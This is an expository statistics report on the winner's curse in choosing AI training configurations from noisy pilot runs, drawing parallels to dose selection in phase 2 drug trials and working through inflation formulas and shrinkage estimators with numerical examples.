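# The winner's curse in choosing AI training configurations from pilot runs, and whether shrinkage corrects it

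## Pilot runs, phase 2 trials and the noise in their scores

The winner's curse is the tendency of the best of several noisy measurements to be too high. The top result among many candidates is partly due to merit and partly due to luck, and the luck does not carry over to the next measurement. In AI development, the problem arises when a developer tries several ways of building a model in small, cheap runs and reports the score of the best one. Clinical statisticians know it from drug trials, where a company tests several doses and selects the most promising one for further testing. Many of their remedies use shrinkage, which means moving an observed result toward the average of its group.

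### A developer with eight data recipes

Suppose a developer has eight candidate mixtures of training data and the budget for one full training run. The developer trains a small model on each candidate and one on the mixture already in use, then gives all nine models the same 400 test questions. The model trained on the current mixture gets 70% right. The best of the other eight gets 73%, so the developer picks its mixture and reports a gain of 3 points.

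Each mixture is a *configuration*, one candidate way of building or changing a model. A prompt, a hyperparameter setting or a safety intervention would also count. The small runs are *pilot runs*, the mixture already in use is the *baseline*, and the 400 questions used to choose between configurations are the *selection set*. The configuration with the best observed score is the *winner*, and its uncorrected score of 73% is the *naive estimate*. A *fresh set* contains only test items that were not used to make the choice.

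*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) studied the choice among 25 data recipes by training models on each recipe at 14 sizes, up to a billion parameters. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studied candidates that take less compute, which were instructions that language models rewrote for themselves. The models wrote four new versions per round, and Hu and Tang scored each one alongside the version in use on 16, 64 or 256 items. They also set aside 600 items as a fresh set.

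*Inflation* is the winner's score on the selection set minus its true score, meaning the score it would get over the long run. *Overstatement* is the reported gain over the baseline minus the true gain. Suppose the winner scores 73% and the baseline 70%, but their true scores are 71% and 70.5%. The inflation is 2 points. The reported gain is 3 points and the true gain is only half a point, so the overstatement is 2.5 points. It is larger than the inflation because it also includes the baseline's bad luck, which lowered the baseline's score by half a point.

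### The same choice in a drug trial

eCFR's *§ 312.21 Phases of an investigation*, the passage of US federal regulations on the subject, divides the testing of a new drug into three phases. Phase 1 gives the drug to people for the first time, usually 20 to 80 of them, to learn how the body handles it and what side effects come with higher doses. Phase 2 examines whether the drug works in patients who have the disease, usually with no more than several hundred of them. Phase 3 enrolls several hundred to several thousand people and gathers the further evidence needed to weigh benefits against risks.

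A phase 2 trial might compare four doses with a placebo, assigning 80 patients to each of the five groups. Each group is an *arm*, and the placebo group is the *control*. The company judges the doses by an *endpoint*, such as the share of patients whose symptoms clear within twelve weeks, and takes the dose with the best result into phase 3. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* (Robertson, Choodari‐Oskooei and colleagues, 2023) points out that an exaggerated result can send an ineffective treatment on to phase 3, while an underestimate can end work on a treatment that would have helped.

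A company can also choose a treatment and confirm its effect in one trial. In the two-stage *drop-the-loser* design, patients in the first stage receive one of several experimental treatments or the control. At a planned interim analysis, the company drops every experimental arm except the best, which continues with the control into a second stage with new patients. (*Adaptive design methods in clinical trials*, a review, notes that some clinical scientists prefer the name "pick-the-winner".) In *A multi-stage drop-the-losers design for multi-arm clinical trials*, Wason, Stallard and colleagues (2016) stress that one advantage is that the number of patients is known from the start, which makes such a trial easier to fund than one that may stop at any interim analysis.

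Bowden, Brannath and Glimm (2014) formalize the design in *Empirical Bayes estimation of the selected treatment mean*. The first-stage results of the k experimental arms are X₁, …, X_k, and the winner, arm s, is the one with the largest X. The second stage yields another estimate for that arm, Y_s, from patients whose results played no part in the selection. The conventional final estimate averages X_s and Y_s, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. Trial statisticians call this the maximum likelihood estimate, or the naive estimate. Y_s is free of selection bias, but X_s was selected for being the largest, so the average still contains part of the excess in X_s, or half of it if the two stages are equally precise.

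The FDA's draft guideline *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), written by an international council of drug regulators and companies, warns that picking the treatment with the largest interim estimate leads on average to overestimating its effect. The draft accepts an interim choice between two doses in a confirmatory trial, but expects the company to have compared a wider range of doses in earlier trials.

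### How noisy is a score of 70%?

The questions in an evaluation are a sample, much as the patients in a trial are. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats them as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions. A model's *true score* is its average over that population, and its observed score estimates that average.

The size of the error follows from the arithmetic of right and wrong answers. If a model answers a randomly drawn question correctly with probability p, the result is 1 or 0 and its variance is p(1 − p). Averaging n independent results divides the variance by n. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the observed and the true score, is the square root of that:

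σ = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a model that gets 70% right on 400 items, the standard error is σ = √(0.7 × 0.3/400) = 0.023, or 2.3 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 65.5% to 74.5%, which includes the winner's 73%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items. On 64 items it would be 5.7 points, and on 16 items, the smallest selection set that Hu and Tang used, it would be 11.5.

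The formula assumes that the items are independent, but often they are not. Some reading tests ask many questions about each passage, so a model that misreads one passage loses several points at once. Miller accounted for this grouping in one such test, DROP, and found an error three times as large as the simple formula gave.

There is also noise in the answers themselves, since a language model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise and separates it from data noise, which comes from having drawn these questions and not others. The two variances add up to the total. A developer can shrink prediction noise by asking each question several times and averaging, but repeated asking does nothing about data noise. In an example that Miller works through, with question difficulty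 spread evenly from impossible to trivial, asking everything twice cuts the total variance by a third, and no amount of repetition can cut it by more than two thirds. (For pilot training runs the random seed adds further noise, which scoring one trained model again and again will not reveal.)

How much σ matters depends on the standard deviation of the candidates' true scores, which this report calls the *true spread*, τ. If errors are independent, the variance of the observed scores is about σ² + τ². For example, if the eight data recipes have a true spread of 1 point and each score has a standard error of 2.3 points, the observed scores will have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. A developer looking at the ranking would see what appear to be real differences between the recipes, but roughly 84% of the variance would be noise.

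### Two configurations on the same items

What the developer wants to know is usually whether one configuration beats another, and here the shared selection set helps a lot. If the 400 questions happen to include too many hard ones, every model's score falls, but the gap between two models hardly moves. For two scores A and B,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is positive when the two models tend to do well on the same questions. If the models are tested on separate sets of questions, the covariance is zero, so the last term drops out and the difference is noisier than either score.

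It is easiest to see by counting. Suppose the 73% winner and the 70% baseline got the same result on 360 of the 400 questions. On the other 40, only the winner was right 26 times and only the baseline was right 14 times. Those 40 questions contain all the evidence about which model is better. If q is the share of questions on which the two disagree and Δ is the difference in accuracy, the standard error of the difference is √((q − Δ²)/n). With q = 0.10 and Δ = 0.03 it comes to 1.6 points. Had the developer scored the models on two separate sets of 400 questions, it would have been 3.2. The same 3-point gain is a little under one standard error in the second case and nearly two in the first. (Even two would be less impressive than it sounds, because the developer picked this configuration for having the largest gain of eight.)

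Wang measured the effect of pairing across more than a hundred thousand pairs of models. On many evaluations the paired standard error was close to √(p(1 − p)/n), the error of a single score, while the unpaired error would be about 1.4 times as large. The paired error can be smaller still when the candidates are closely related. For the rewritten instructions that Hu and Tang tested, the per-item variance of the difference ranged from about 0.03 to 0.2, which would give a standard error of between 0.9 and 2.2 points on 400 items.

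The drug company cannot do this, because each patient in this kind of trial takes only one dose. With 400 patients split evenly across five arms, each arm has 80. At a response rate of 70%, the standard error is 5.1 percentage points for each arm and 7.2 points for the difference between a dose and the placebo.

Trials and pilots both compare every candidate with the same baseline, so a baseline that scores low by chance inflates all the measured gains. In the equal-sized trial arms that Wason and colleagues analyze, this gives any two comparisons with the control a correlation of one half, because half of the noise variance in a measured effect comes from the control and half from the arm's own patients. Hu and Tang found a similar split in their language-model runs, where 44% to 60% of the noise variance in a measured gain came from the individual candidate. Only this individual noise can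 affect which candidate wins, since the shared noise raises or lowers all the gains together.

### Bias, variance and mean squared error

An estimator is a rule for turning data into an estimate. Its *bias* is the average of its estimates over many repetitions of the study, minus the true value. Its *variance* measures how much the estimates scatter around their average. The observed score of a configuration that the developer named in advance has variance but no bias, whereas the winner's observed score is biased upward by an amount that depends on the noise and the number of candidates.

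*Mean squared error* is the average squared distance between estimate and truth, and it equals the variance plus the square of the bias. An unbiased estimator with a standard error of 3 points has a mean squared error of 9. One that runs a point too high on average but has a standard error of 2 points has a mean squared error of 4 + 1 = 5, so it will usually land closer to the truth. Robertson, Choodari‐Oskooei and colleagues (2022), in *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs I*, describe this trade-off as a persistent difficulty in analysing trials that select arms partway through, because removing the bias entirely tends to reduce precision.

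People disagree about whether to favor low bias or low mean squared error. Bowden and colleagues think mean squared error is a far better measure of an estimator than bias alone, which is a good part of the argument for shrinkage. In its draft guideline, the FDA asks companies to report both, but it expects little or no bias in the main estimate of a confirmatory trial. The disagreement probably comes from how the estimates are used. A regulator relies on estimates from many companies, each with a reason to prefer a high one, and a consistent upward bias would distort all of them. A developer deciding whether to pay for a full training run has one estimate to act on and mostly wants it to be close to the true value.

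### Matching the trial to the pilot

The table sets the parts of a trial beside their counterparts in a pilot. A question mark means that the match is doubtful.

| Drug trial | AI pilot | What is in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | Configuration | Little, if the list of candidates is fixed in advance |
| Patient | Test item? | A patient takes one dose, but every configuration can answer every item |
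| Control group | Baseline | Little, unless the baseline is itself an earlier winner |
| Endpoint | Score on the selection set? | Whether the test measures what the developer cares about |
| Stage 2 data | Scores on a fresh set? | Whether the developer collects any |
| Phase 3 trial | Full training run? | Whether the full run tests the same thing as the pilot |

Wang observes that a model can answer a question again as if for the first time, whereas nobody can undo a medical treatment to get another independent sample from the same person. Pilot runs can therefore be much less noisy than trials of the same size. But the errors of different configurations are correlated because they share test items, so a formula that assumes separate patients in each arm will get the noise wrong unless it is adjusted.

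A developer who chooses a configuration on one test and reports its score on another may still overestimate its performance. According to the FDA draft, the overestimation in a trial persists even when the company selects on a different endpoint that it expects to predict the main one.

Practice differs most in stage 2. A drop-the-loser trial needs new patients to finish, whereas an AI developer can finish without new evaluation items, and Hu and Tang note that most self-improving systems use the same selection set every round. The baseline in such a system soon becomes an earlier winner with an inflated score, while a trial's control arm is not chosen for its results.

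The comparison in the last row of the table may be the hardest to defend. Phase 3 tests the same drug as phase 2 on more people, but a full training run produces a new, larger model, and the best recipe at the small size may not be the best at the large one. When Magnusson and colleagues used models with 150 million parameters to predict which of two recipes would do better at 1 billion, they were right about 80% of the time. Correcting for lucky test items cannot fix a wrong prediction when the ranking itself changes with model size. Trial statisticians built their estimators for the left-hand column, and these may not work for the right-hand one.

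## Why the best observed score is too high

Suppose two prompts both have a true score of 70%, and test noise makes each observed score either 2 points too high or 2 points too low, with equal chances. Each observed score is right on average, but the higher of the two is not. Of the four equally likely pairs of results, three include at least one score of 72%, and in the fourth both scores are 68%. A developer who always reports the higher score will therefore report 71% on average, one point above the true score.

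More generally, let θ_k be the true score of configuration k and X_k its observed score, and suppose every observed score is unbiased, so that E[X_k] = θ_k. Let s be the winner. The winner's curse is the fact that

E[X_s] ≥ E[θ_s]

with a strict inequality whenever noise can put the wrong configuration on top. The proof is short. The winner's observed score is at least as high as the observed score of the truly best configuration, which is right on average. So the winner's observed score averages at least the highest true score on the list, and the winner's own true score cannot be higher than that. The argument works for noise of any shape, and the errors need not be independent. (Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, get the same result from the fact that the maximum is a convex function.)

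The winning score tends to be too high because a configuration is more likely to win when the test overestimates it. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) shows this with two treatments. If treatment B's observed result is 71, treatment A wins only with a result above 71. A's winning results therefore form a bell curve with everything below 71 cut off, and their average is higher than the average of the whole curve, which is A's true effect. The same is true of B when B wins. If A is far better than B, the cut removes almost nothing and the bias nearly disappears.

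The name "winner's curse" comes from auctions. When several oil companies estimate the value of a drilling site and the highest bidder gets it, that company has probably overestimated the site by more than its rivals did. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the version with one decision maker, who evaluates several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. That person should expect to be disappointed even if every estimate is unbiased, because picking the highest estimate favors options that were overestimated. Gelman, in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), credits the term to Smith and Winkler. Strictly speaking, a developer choosing among pilot runs faces the optimizer's curse, but papers on trials and on language models mostly call it the winner's curse.

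### A formula for the inflation

Suppose the true scores of K candidates come from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and each observed score is the true score plus an independent normal error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The observed scores are then normal with mean μ and variance σ² + τ².

Let κ_K be the average of the highest of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four and 1.42 for eight. Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018), in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, show how to calculate it. If F(x) is the chance that one draw falls below x, the chance that all K do is F(x)^K. That gives the distribution of the highest draw, and its mean is κ_K. The winner's observed score therefore averages

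E[X_s] = μ + κ_K √(σ² + τ²)

Only part of this lead over μ is real. A candidate with observed score X has an expected true score of μ + (X − μ) τ²/(σ² + τ²), because τ²/(σ² + τ²) is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from real differences. This holds for the winner as well, since the choice uses nothing but the observed scores. The winner's true score therefore averages

E[θ_s] = μ + κ_K τ²/√(σ² + τ²)

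Subtracting the true score from the observed one leaves

inflation = κ_K σ²/√(σ² + τ²)

For the developer with eight data recipes and 400 test items, σ is 2.29 points at a true score of about 70%, and κ_8 is 1.42. If all eight recipes are equally good, τ is zero and the formula reduces to κ_8 σ, so the winner's score is 3.3 points too high, which is more than the 3-point gain the developer reported. If the true spread τ is 2 points, the winner scores 4.3 points above the group average, of which 1.9 points are real and about 2.5 are inflation.

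The usual confidence interval does not account for choosing the highest score. If the eight recipes are equally good and their errors are independent, the winner's 95% interval misses the true score whenever the highest of the eight scores is more than 1.96 standard errors too high, so it contains the true score only 0.975⁸ ≈ 82% of the time. With 50 recipes, this falls to 28%. Andrews and colleagues plot the same decline for 2, 10 and 50 policies, and find reasonable coverage only for 2.

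### More candidates and more items

The table shows how the inflation depends on the size of the selection set for eight candidates with true scores near 70% and independent errors.

| Test items | Inflation if all candidates are equal | Inflation if the true spread is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.5 points | 6.0 points |
| 400 | 3.3 points | 2.5 points |
| 1,600 | 1.6 points | 0.8 points |
| 6,400 | 0.8 points | 0.2 points |

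When the candidates are equally good, quadrupling the number of items halves the inflation. When they really differ, the inflation falls faster once σ is well below τ, because the best recipe then usually gets the highest score. With 100 items the columns barely differ, because the noise is much larger than the true spread of 2 points.

Inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates. With 400 items and a true spread of 2 points, going from two candidates to eight raises the inflation from 1.0 to 2.5 points, but going from eight to 32 raises it only to 3.6. The winner's true score also rises. The real and lucky parts of the winner's lead are both proportional to κ_K, so luck accounts for the same share of the lead, σ²/(σ² + τ²), however many candidates there are. In this example, that share is 57%. A developer who tries more recipes will usually end up with a better one and a more exaggerated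 score, unless the recipes are all equally good, in which case only the exaggeration grows.

The formula treats the true scores as random draws. Smith and Winkler instead simulated a choice among three options with fixed, evenly spaced true values. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports an expected disappointment of 0.85 standard errors when all three values were equal. When neighbouring options were one standard error apart, the expected disappointment was 0.54, and the decision maker picked the best option 73% of the time. At a spacing of three standard errors, the figures were 0.07 and 98%. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of an error in the simulation. The bias therefore shrinks more slowly as the options move apart than that paper suggested.

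### What shared test items change

The calculations so far assume independent errors, but configurations that answer the same questions share part of their error, and that part does not affect which one wins. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, note that models trained from a common base model often succeed or fail on the same items. Hu and Tang derive the inflation formula with the shared error separated out. The shared error averages zero on a fresh selection set, so the formula is the same except that σ measures only the error specific to each candidate.

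This can make a large difference. In the earlier example, the winner and the baseline disagreed on 40 of the 400 questions. Suppose any two of the nine models disagree that often. If two of them are equally good, the variance of the difference between their scores is 0.10/400, and each model contributes half of that. The individual error is then 1.1 points instead of 2.29. The expected inflation falls from 3.3 points to 1.6 if the recipes are equally good, and from 2.5 to 0.8 if the true spread is 2 points. The developer's 3-point gain now looks better, because it is nearly twice what luck alone would produce on average.

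A developer who uses the standard error of a single score in the formula will therefore usually overestimate the inflation. An accurate estimate requires the item-by-item results, which the selection run has already produced.

### Regret, regression to the mean and other relatives

A developer who trusts a noisy ranking may overestimate the winner's score and may also choose a configuration that isn't the best. *Regret* measures the second error. It is the true score of the best configuration minus the true score of the one chosen. In the earlier example, the winner's observed score was 73% and its true score was 71%, so the observed score was 2 points too high. If the best configuration on the list has a true score of 72%, the regret is 1 point.

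Berman and colleagues call the inflation the "selective" winner's curse. They also define a "global" one, which is the winner's observed score minus the true score of the best candidate, so 1 point in this case. The three quantities always satisfy

selective − global = regret

which matters in practice because people use "winner's curse" for both differences. For eight candidates with independent errors of 2.29 points and a true spread of 2 points, the average inflation is 2.5 points and the average regret about 1.0. If the candidates are all equal, the inflation goes up to 3.3 while the regret is zero, since no choice could have been wrong. Correcting the winner's score afterwards does nothing about regret unless the correction also changes which configuration the developer picks.

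The winner's curse is regression to the mean in the highest score. Any score singled out for being extreme tends to be closer to the average on the next test, and that includes the lowest. The recipe that came last out of eight was probably unlucky and would do better on a fresh set. Bajgar and colleagues express regression to the mean through the correlation ρ between validation scores, which a researcher uses to choose, and test scores. If a researcher trains the same model K times and keeps the run with the best validation score, its expected test score is above the average run's by κ_K times ρ times the standard deviation of the test scores. In some of their experiments ρ was almost zero, so picking the best run barely raised the expected test score.

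Selection can also bias the result of a single candidate if people keep or report it only when it does well. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, describe this problem in online experiments, where the bias grows with the noise and with the threshold a result has to pass, and falls as the true effect gets larger. Hu and Tang work out a case in which a change is truly one standard error worse than the baseline, and the developer accepts it only if it appears better. That happens about one time in six, and the measured gain is then too high by 1.53 standard errors on average. If the standard error of the difference is 1.6 points, a recipe that is truly 1.6 points worse would, when accepted, appear 0.8 points better on average.

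Selective publication has the same effect on a whole research field. It also hides the losing results, so readers cannot estimate the true spread and correct the winning score, as a developer with all eight pilot scores can. Bajgar and colleagues looked at more than ten papers that had tested models on one reading-comprehension dataset. Most reported only the best single model's score, without saying how many models the researchers had trained. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, showed that this number can decide which method looks better. When they compared two text classifiers, logistic regression had the higher expected best score if researchers tried fewer than ten hyperparameter settings, and a neural network did if they tried more. They propose plotting the expected best validation score against the number of settings tried.

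Overfitting through repeated reuse of the same items is harder to analyze because the developer uses the scores to design new candidates. These may keep whatever made the old ones lucky on those items, so the inflation can build up over many rounds. The formula does not cover this case because it assumes that the scores did not influence the list of candidates.

Evidence is mixed on how much reusing evaluation data inflates scores. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, cite a study that found little overfitting in Kaggle machine-learning competitions despite heavy reuse of the public test sets, and another in which a search algorithm that learns from earlier scores overfitted more than random search. *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026) compared automatic search methods over 200 iterations. Validation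 results were consistently a little better than test results, but the two improved together, and no method overfitted enough to make stopping early worthwhile. Hu and Tang found far more overfitting in their self-improvement loops, where final scores were inflated by 13 to 20 points with 16 reused items and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

Reusing test items can also hide a real gain. If nobody chose the baseline for its score, its error averages zero, and the measured gain is overstated on average by the winner's inflation. But if the baseline is an earlier winner and the developer compares a new version with it on the items used to select that baseline, the baseline's inflation is subtracted from the measured gain. If the old score is 2 points too high and the new one half a point too high, the measured gain is 1.5 points too low. Chen and Li observed reductions of 1.07 to 1.75 points from this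 cause when they took the best of several models, trained it further and tested it again on the same items. They regard this effect as a safeguard because it makes harmful updates less likely to pass, although some helpful updates will fail too.

### How much inflation people have measured

The smallest measured effects come from large test sets. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, investigated a mistake in Orcetra, their own AutoML system, which automatically searches through learning algorithms and their settings. Orcetra had appeared to beat two established competitors on 57.1% of 513 datasets. But it scored every candidate on the test data and reported the best result, while the competitors used the test data once. It also ran for about twice its allotted time.

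Zhang and Zhao then reran the search on part of the collection, recording each candidate's score on both a validation split and the test split. For each dataset, they took the best test score among the first K candidates and subtracted the test score of the candidate with the best validation score. Averaged over 58 classification datasets, the difference was 0.11 points with 2 candidates, 0.13 with 10 and 0.27 with 80. The increase was not steady, and few searches reached 80 candidates, so the last figure is less informative than it looks. On average, the difference should be close to the inflation, because the validation split was nearly as large as the test split and selecting on either would yield about equally good models. It is not an exact measure, because the two scores may come from different models.

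These numbers are much lower than Zhang and Zhao's rough prediction of 1.30 points. They had multiplied the standard error of a single score by √(2 ln K), a common approximation to κ_K, and they attributed most of the discrepancy to the shared test rows. Part of it comes from the approximation, which gives 2.72 for their assumed 40 candidates, while the exact κ_40 is about 2.16. The median search in the rerun also tried only 16 candidates, for which κ is 1.77. Using that value would lower the prediction to about 0.85 points, still three times the measured value. Shared rows probably explain much of the rest, along with real differences between the candidates, which the prediction ignored.

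An average of a quarter of a point can still matter. On two thirds of the 79 classification datasets in one comparison, the validation and test splits gave the same final score, so choosing on the test data gained nothing. On one dataset it gained 3.25 points. When Zhang and Zhao changed only the selection rule, Orcetra's share of wins fell from 37.5% to 32.7% of 104 datasets, because many of the margins were tiny. (Most of the system's original lead, however, came from the extra computing time.)

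In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for eleven open-weight language models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. They used random search and DSPy, an automatic prompt optimizer. With random search, the best prompt's score exceeded their reference value by 3.06 points in mathematics and 1.90 points in law. With DSPy, it exceeded the reference value by 1.43 points in mathematics and 1.01 points in law.

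These gaps overstate the inflation because they include the winner's real advantage over the other prompts. The reference is a weighted average over all the prompts on the shortlist, and the weights are nearly equal, with a prompt that scores 40% getting only about a tenth more weight than one that scores 30%. Zhang and colleagues also report a more useful estimate for comparison. They chose the best prompt on half the items and scored it on the other half, averaging over ten random splits. The naive score was 0.7 to 0.9 points above this estimate for both subjects and both search methods. Even that difference is probably slightly more than the inflation, since a prompt chosen on half the items will tend to be slightly worse than one chosen on all of them.

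The inflation is larger when data is scarce. Schneider and colleagues reanalyzed 14,400 random searches, each of which tried 500 hyperparameter settings, and fitted a statistical model to the gap between the winner's validation and test results. For a simple learning algorithm tuned on 500 examples, with a fifth of them as the selection set, the estimated inflation is about 3 points of accuracy. With 5,000 examples, it is about half a point. Cross-validation, in which every example takes a turn in the selection set, also helps. Repeating it five times on the 500 examples reduces the estimate to about 0.2 points. Inflation was higher for more flexible learning algorithms, by around 2 points for the popular method CatBoost.

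Schneider and colleagues were more interested in whether noise led to worse choices. They define *overtuning* as the true error of the current winner minus the lowest true error of any configuration that has led the search so far. It is a form of regret that counts only configurations the search had picked as winners and then dropped. Across seven published collections of tuning experiments, about 60% of the searches showed no overtuning. In about 10%, the chosen configuration was worse than the default or the first one tried. That share ranged from almost zero in one collection to more than 15% in two others. These percentages leave out the 38.5% of searches in which tuning never improved the test result by at least 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. Ending up worse than the starting point may well be more common in those searches, because they had so little to gain.

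Inflation is necessary for overtuning but does not always cause it. If noise raises all the leading candidates' scores by the same amount, their ranking is still correct. Schneider and colleagues consider the gap between validation and test scores a side issue because tuning uses validation scores only to rank the candidates. That seems right for someone who will use the winner whatever its score, but a developer deciding whether a gain is worth the cost of a full training run needs to know the size of the gain.

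## How shrinkage estimates the winner's true score

The inflation formula describes an average over many pilots, but it is derived from a rule for the expected true score of one candidate. Shrinkage applies that rule to the winner of a single pilot. The rule needs the group average μ and the true spread τ, which a developer doesn't know and has to estimate from the candidates' pilot scores.

### Weighing a score against its group

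Suppose for the moment that the developer does know μ and τ. The normal distribution of true scores behind the inflation formula then describes what the developer expects of a recipe before any testing, and statisticians call it the *prior*. By Bayes' rule, the density of the true score θ given the observed score X, called the *posterior*, is proportional to the prior density of θ times the density of X given θ. Leaving out constants, its logarithm is

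−(θ − μ)²/(2τ²) − (X − θ)²/(2σ²)

This is quadratic in θ, so the posterior is also a normal distribution, with its mean at the peak. At the peak the derivative is zero, which means that (θ − μ)/τ² = (X − θ)/σ². Solving for θ gives the expected true score from the inflation formula, which statisticians call the *posterior mean*:

μ + (X − μ) × τ²/(τ² + σ²)

Shrinkage multiplies the candidate's lead over the group mean μ by τ²/(τ² + σ²). The posterior variance is σ² multiplied by the same fraction. With μ = 70, τ = 2 and σ = 2.29, the fraction is 0.43. A candidate that scored 74.5% therefore has an estimated true score of 71.9%, with a standard error of 1.5 points instead of 2.3.

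The formula has no term for the selection of a winner. Even so, Pan, Huang and Hwang (2017) note in *Estimation of selected parameters* that a Bayes estimator that ignores the selection works well under its assumed prior.

### Eight scores worked by hand

Suppose a developer tests eight recipes, each on its own 400 questions, and gets scores of 74.5, 72.5, 71.5, 70.5, 70, 69, 67.5 and 64.5. Their mean is 70, and σ² is 5.25, the square of 2.29. The developer doesn't know the true mean μ or the true spread τ, so they estimate both from the scores, a method called *empirical Bayes*.

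The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed an estimator of this kind in 1962. Let X̄ be the mean of the K observed scores and S the sum of their squared deviations from X̄. Lindley's estimate for candidate k is

X̄ + (1 − C)(X_k − X̄), where C = (K − 3)σ²/S

C is the *shrinkage factor*, the share of each deviation that the estimator removes. The deviations are 4.5, 2.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0, −1, −2.5 and −5.5, and their squares add up to 66.5, so C = 5 × 5.25/66.5 = 0.395. The winner keeps 60.5% of its 4.5-point lead over the mean, and its estimate falls from 74.5 to 72.7.

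The formula for C uses K − 3 so that C equals the ideal shrinkage factor, σ²/(σ² + τ²), on average, whatever the true spread is. Since the observed scores have variance σ² + τ², S is on average K − 1 times that variance, and the obvious estimate of the ideal factor would be (K − 1)σ²/S. This estimate is too large on average because S is in the denominator, so an unusually small S raises it by more than an equally unusual large S lowers it. In *Computer Age Statistical Inference*, Efron and Hastie use the chi-squared distribution to show that the average of 1/S is 1/((K − 3)(σ² + τ²)), so multiplying σ²/S by K − 3 gives the ideal factor on average. With eight candidates, using K − 1 would make C 7/5 as large as it should be on average.

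If the scores are very close together, C can exceed 1. The estimates would then overshoot the mean and reverse the ranking, putting the winner last. To prevent this, statisticians cap C at 1, which gives every candidate the group average. Bowden and colleagues call the cap the "plus rule" and note that it further reduces the mean squared error. When eight recipes are equally good, the cap applies about a third of the time.

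Lindley's estimator needs at least four candidates because of the K − 3 in its formula. With three candidates, this term is zero and nothing shrinks, and with two it is negative, so the scores would move apart. For trials with two or three treatments, Robertson and colleagues describe a substitute that takes its estimate from a random-effects model, in which the treatments' true means vary around a common average. For three treatments, Bowden and colleagues also tried replacing K − 3 with K − 2.

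Berman and colleagues give a version that works with two candidates. It subtracts the two error variances from the squared gap between the scores and takes half of the remainder as the estimate of τ². If two prompts score 74 and 70, again with σ² = 5.25, the estimate is (16 − 10.5)/2 = 2.75. Each prompt keeps 34% of its distance from the mean of 72, so the winner's estimated score is 72.7. If the gap were less than 3.2 points, the estimate of τ² would be zero and both prompts would get the same estimated score. Berman and colleagues warn that the estimated spread is noisy with few candidates.

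### How uncertain the true spread is

A more direct estimate of τ² is the sample variance of the scores minus the noise variance. For the eight recipes, this *moment estimate* is 66.5/7 − 5.25 = 4.25, so τ is about 2.1 points. Shrinkage then keeps 4.25/9.5 = 45% of each recipe's deviation, and the winner's estimate is 72.0 instead of Lindley's 72.7.

| Observed score | Lindley's estimate | Moment estimate |
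|---|---|---|
| 74.5 | 72.7 | 72.0 |
| 72.5 | 71.5 | 71.1 |
| 71.5 | 70.9 | 70.7 |
| 70.5 | 70.3 | 70.2 |
| 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| 69.0 | 69.4 | 69.6 |
| 67.5 | 68.5 | 68.9 |
| 64.5 | 66.7 | 67.5 |

Walters's *Empirical Bayes Methods* gives a formula that divides the sum of squares by K instead of K − 1, which lowers the winner's estimate slightly more, to 71.7. The three methods use the same data and model, and in effect differ only in whether they put K − 3, K − 1 or K in the numerator of the shrinkage factor. That choice moves the estimate by a full point with eight candidates, but it would hardly matter with a hundred, where the three values would be 97, 99 and 100.

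Lindley's factor corresponds to a true spread (τ) of 2.8 points, and Walters's formula gives 1.75. Either could be closer, because under the normal model a 95% confidence interval for τ runs from zero to about 5.8 points. At the lower end, all eight recipes are equally good, and shrinkage removes the winner's whole lead, giving an estimate of 70. At the upper end, the differences are mostly real, and shrinkage removes only 13% of the lead, giving an estimate of 73.9.

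The estimators also err in opposite directions. Suppose many groups of eight configurations have a true spread of 2 points. Before any capping, Lindley's estimate of the winner's true score is about 0.4 points too high on average, and the moment estimate is about 0.4 points too low. Putting K − 2 in the numerator makes the average error zero and gives 72.4 for the present winner. The naive estimate is 2.5 points too high on average.

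The developer also needs the right σ. If the eight recipes had been tested on the same questions, as candidates in most pilots are, σ would be the error specific to each candidate, which was 1.1 points in the earlier example. The shrinkage factor for these eight scores would then be 0.09, and the winner's score would fall only to 74.1. Using 2.29 instead would lower the score by about four times as much as it should. Shrinking toward the group average cannot correct the error that the candidates share, because that error raises or lowers the group average too.

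### Why shrinkage helps the winner in particular

In 1993 the statistician J. T. Gene Hwang proved that Lindley's estimate of the winner's true score has a mean squared error no larger than that of the naive estimate. The proof assumes that there are four or more candidates, that their errors are independent and normal with the same known variance, and that their true scores come from one normal distribution. The result holds for any mean and variance of that distribution, so the developer does not need to know either. Carreras and Brannath (2012), in *Shrinkage estimation in two‐stage adaptive designs with midtrial treatment selection*, extended the result to trials that collect a second stage of data on the winner.

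A short calculation shows where the improvement comes from. Even someone who knew μ and τ would be left with the posterior variance, so that part of the error is unavoidable. Both estimators also share an error that comes from the observed group average. They differ only in how much of the winner's lead they wrongly keep or remove, which is

(ideal factor − factor used) × (X_s − X̄)

The naive estimate uses a factor of zero. For Lindley's estimator before capping, the average square of this quantity is 2/(K − 1) times its value for the naive estimate. The ratio is 2/7 with eight candidates and 2/3 with four. With three it is 1, which is no improvement, so the estimator needs at least four.

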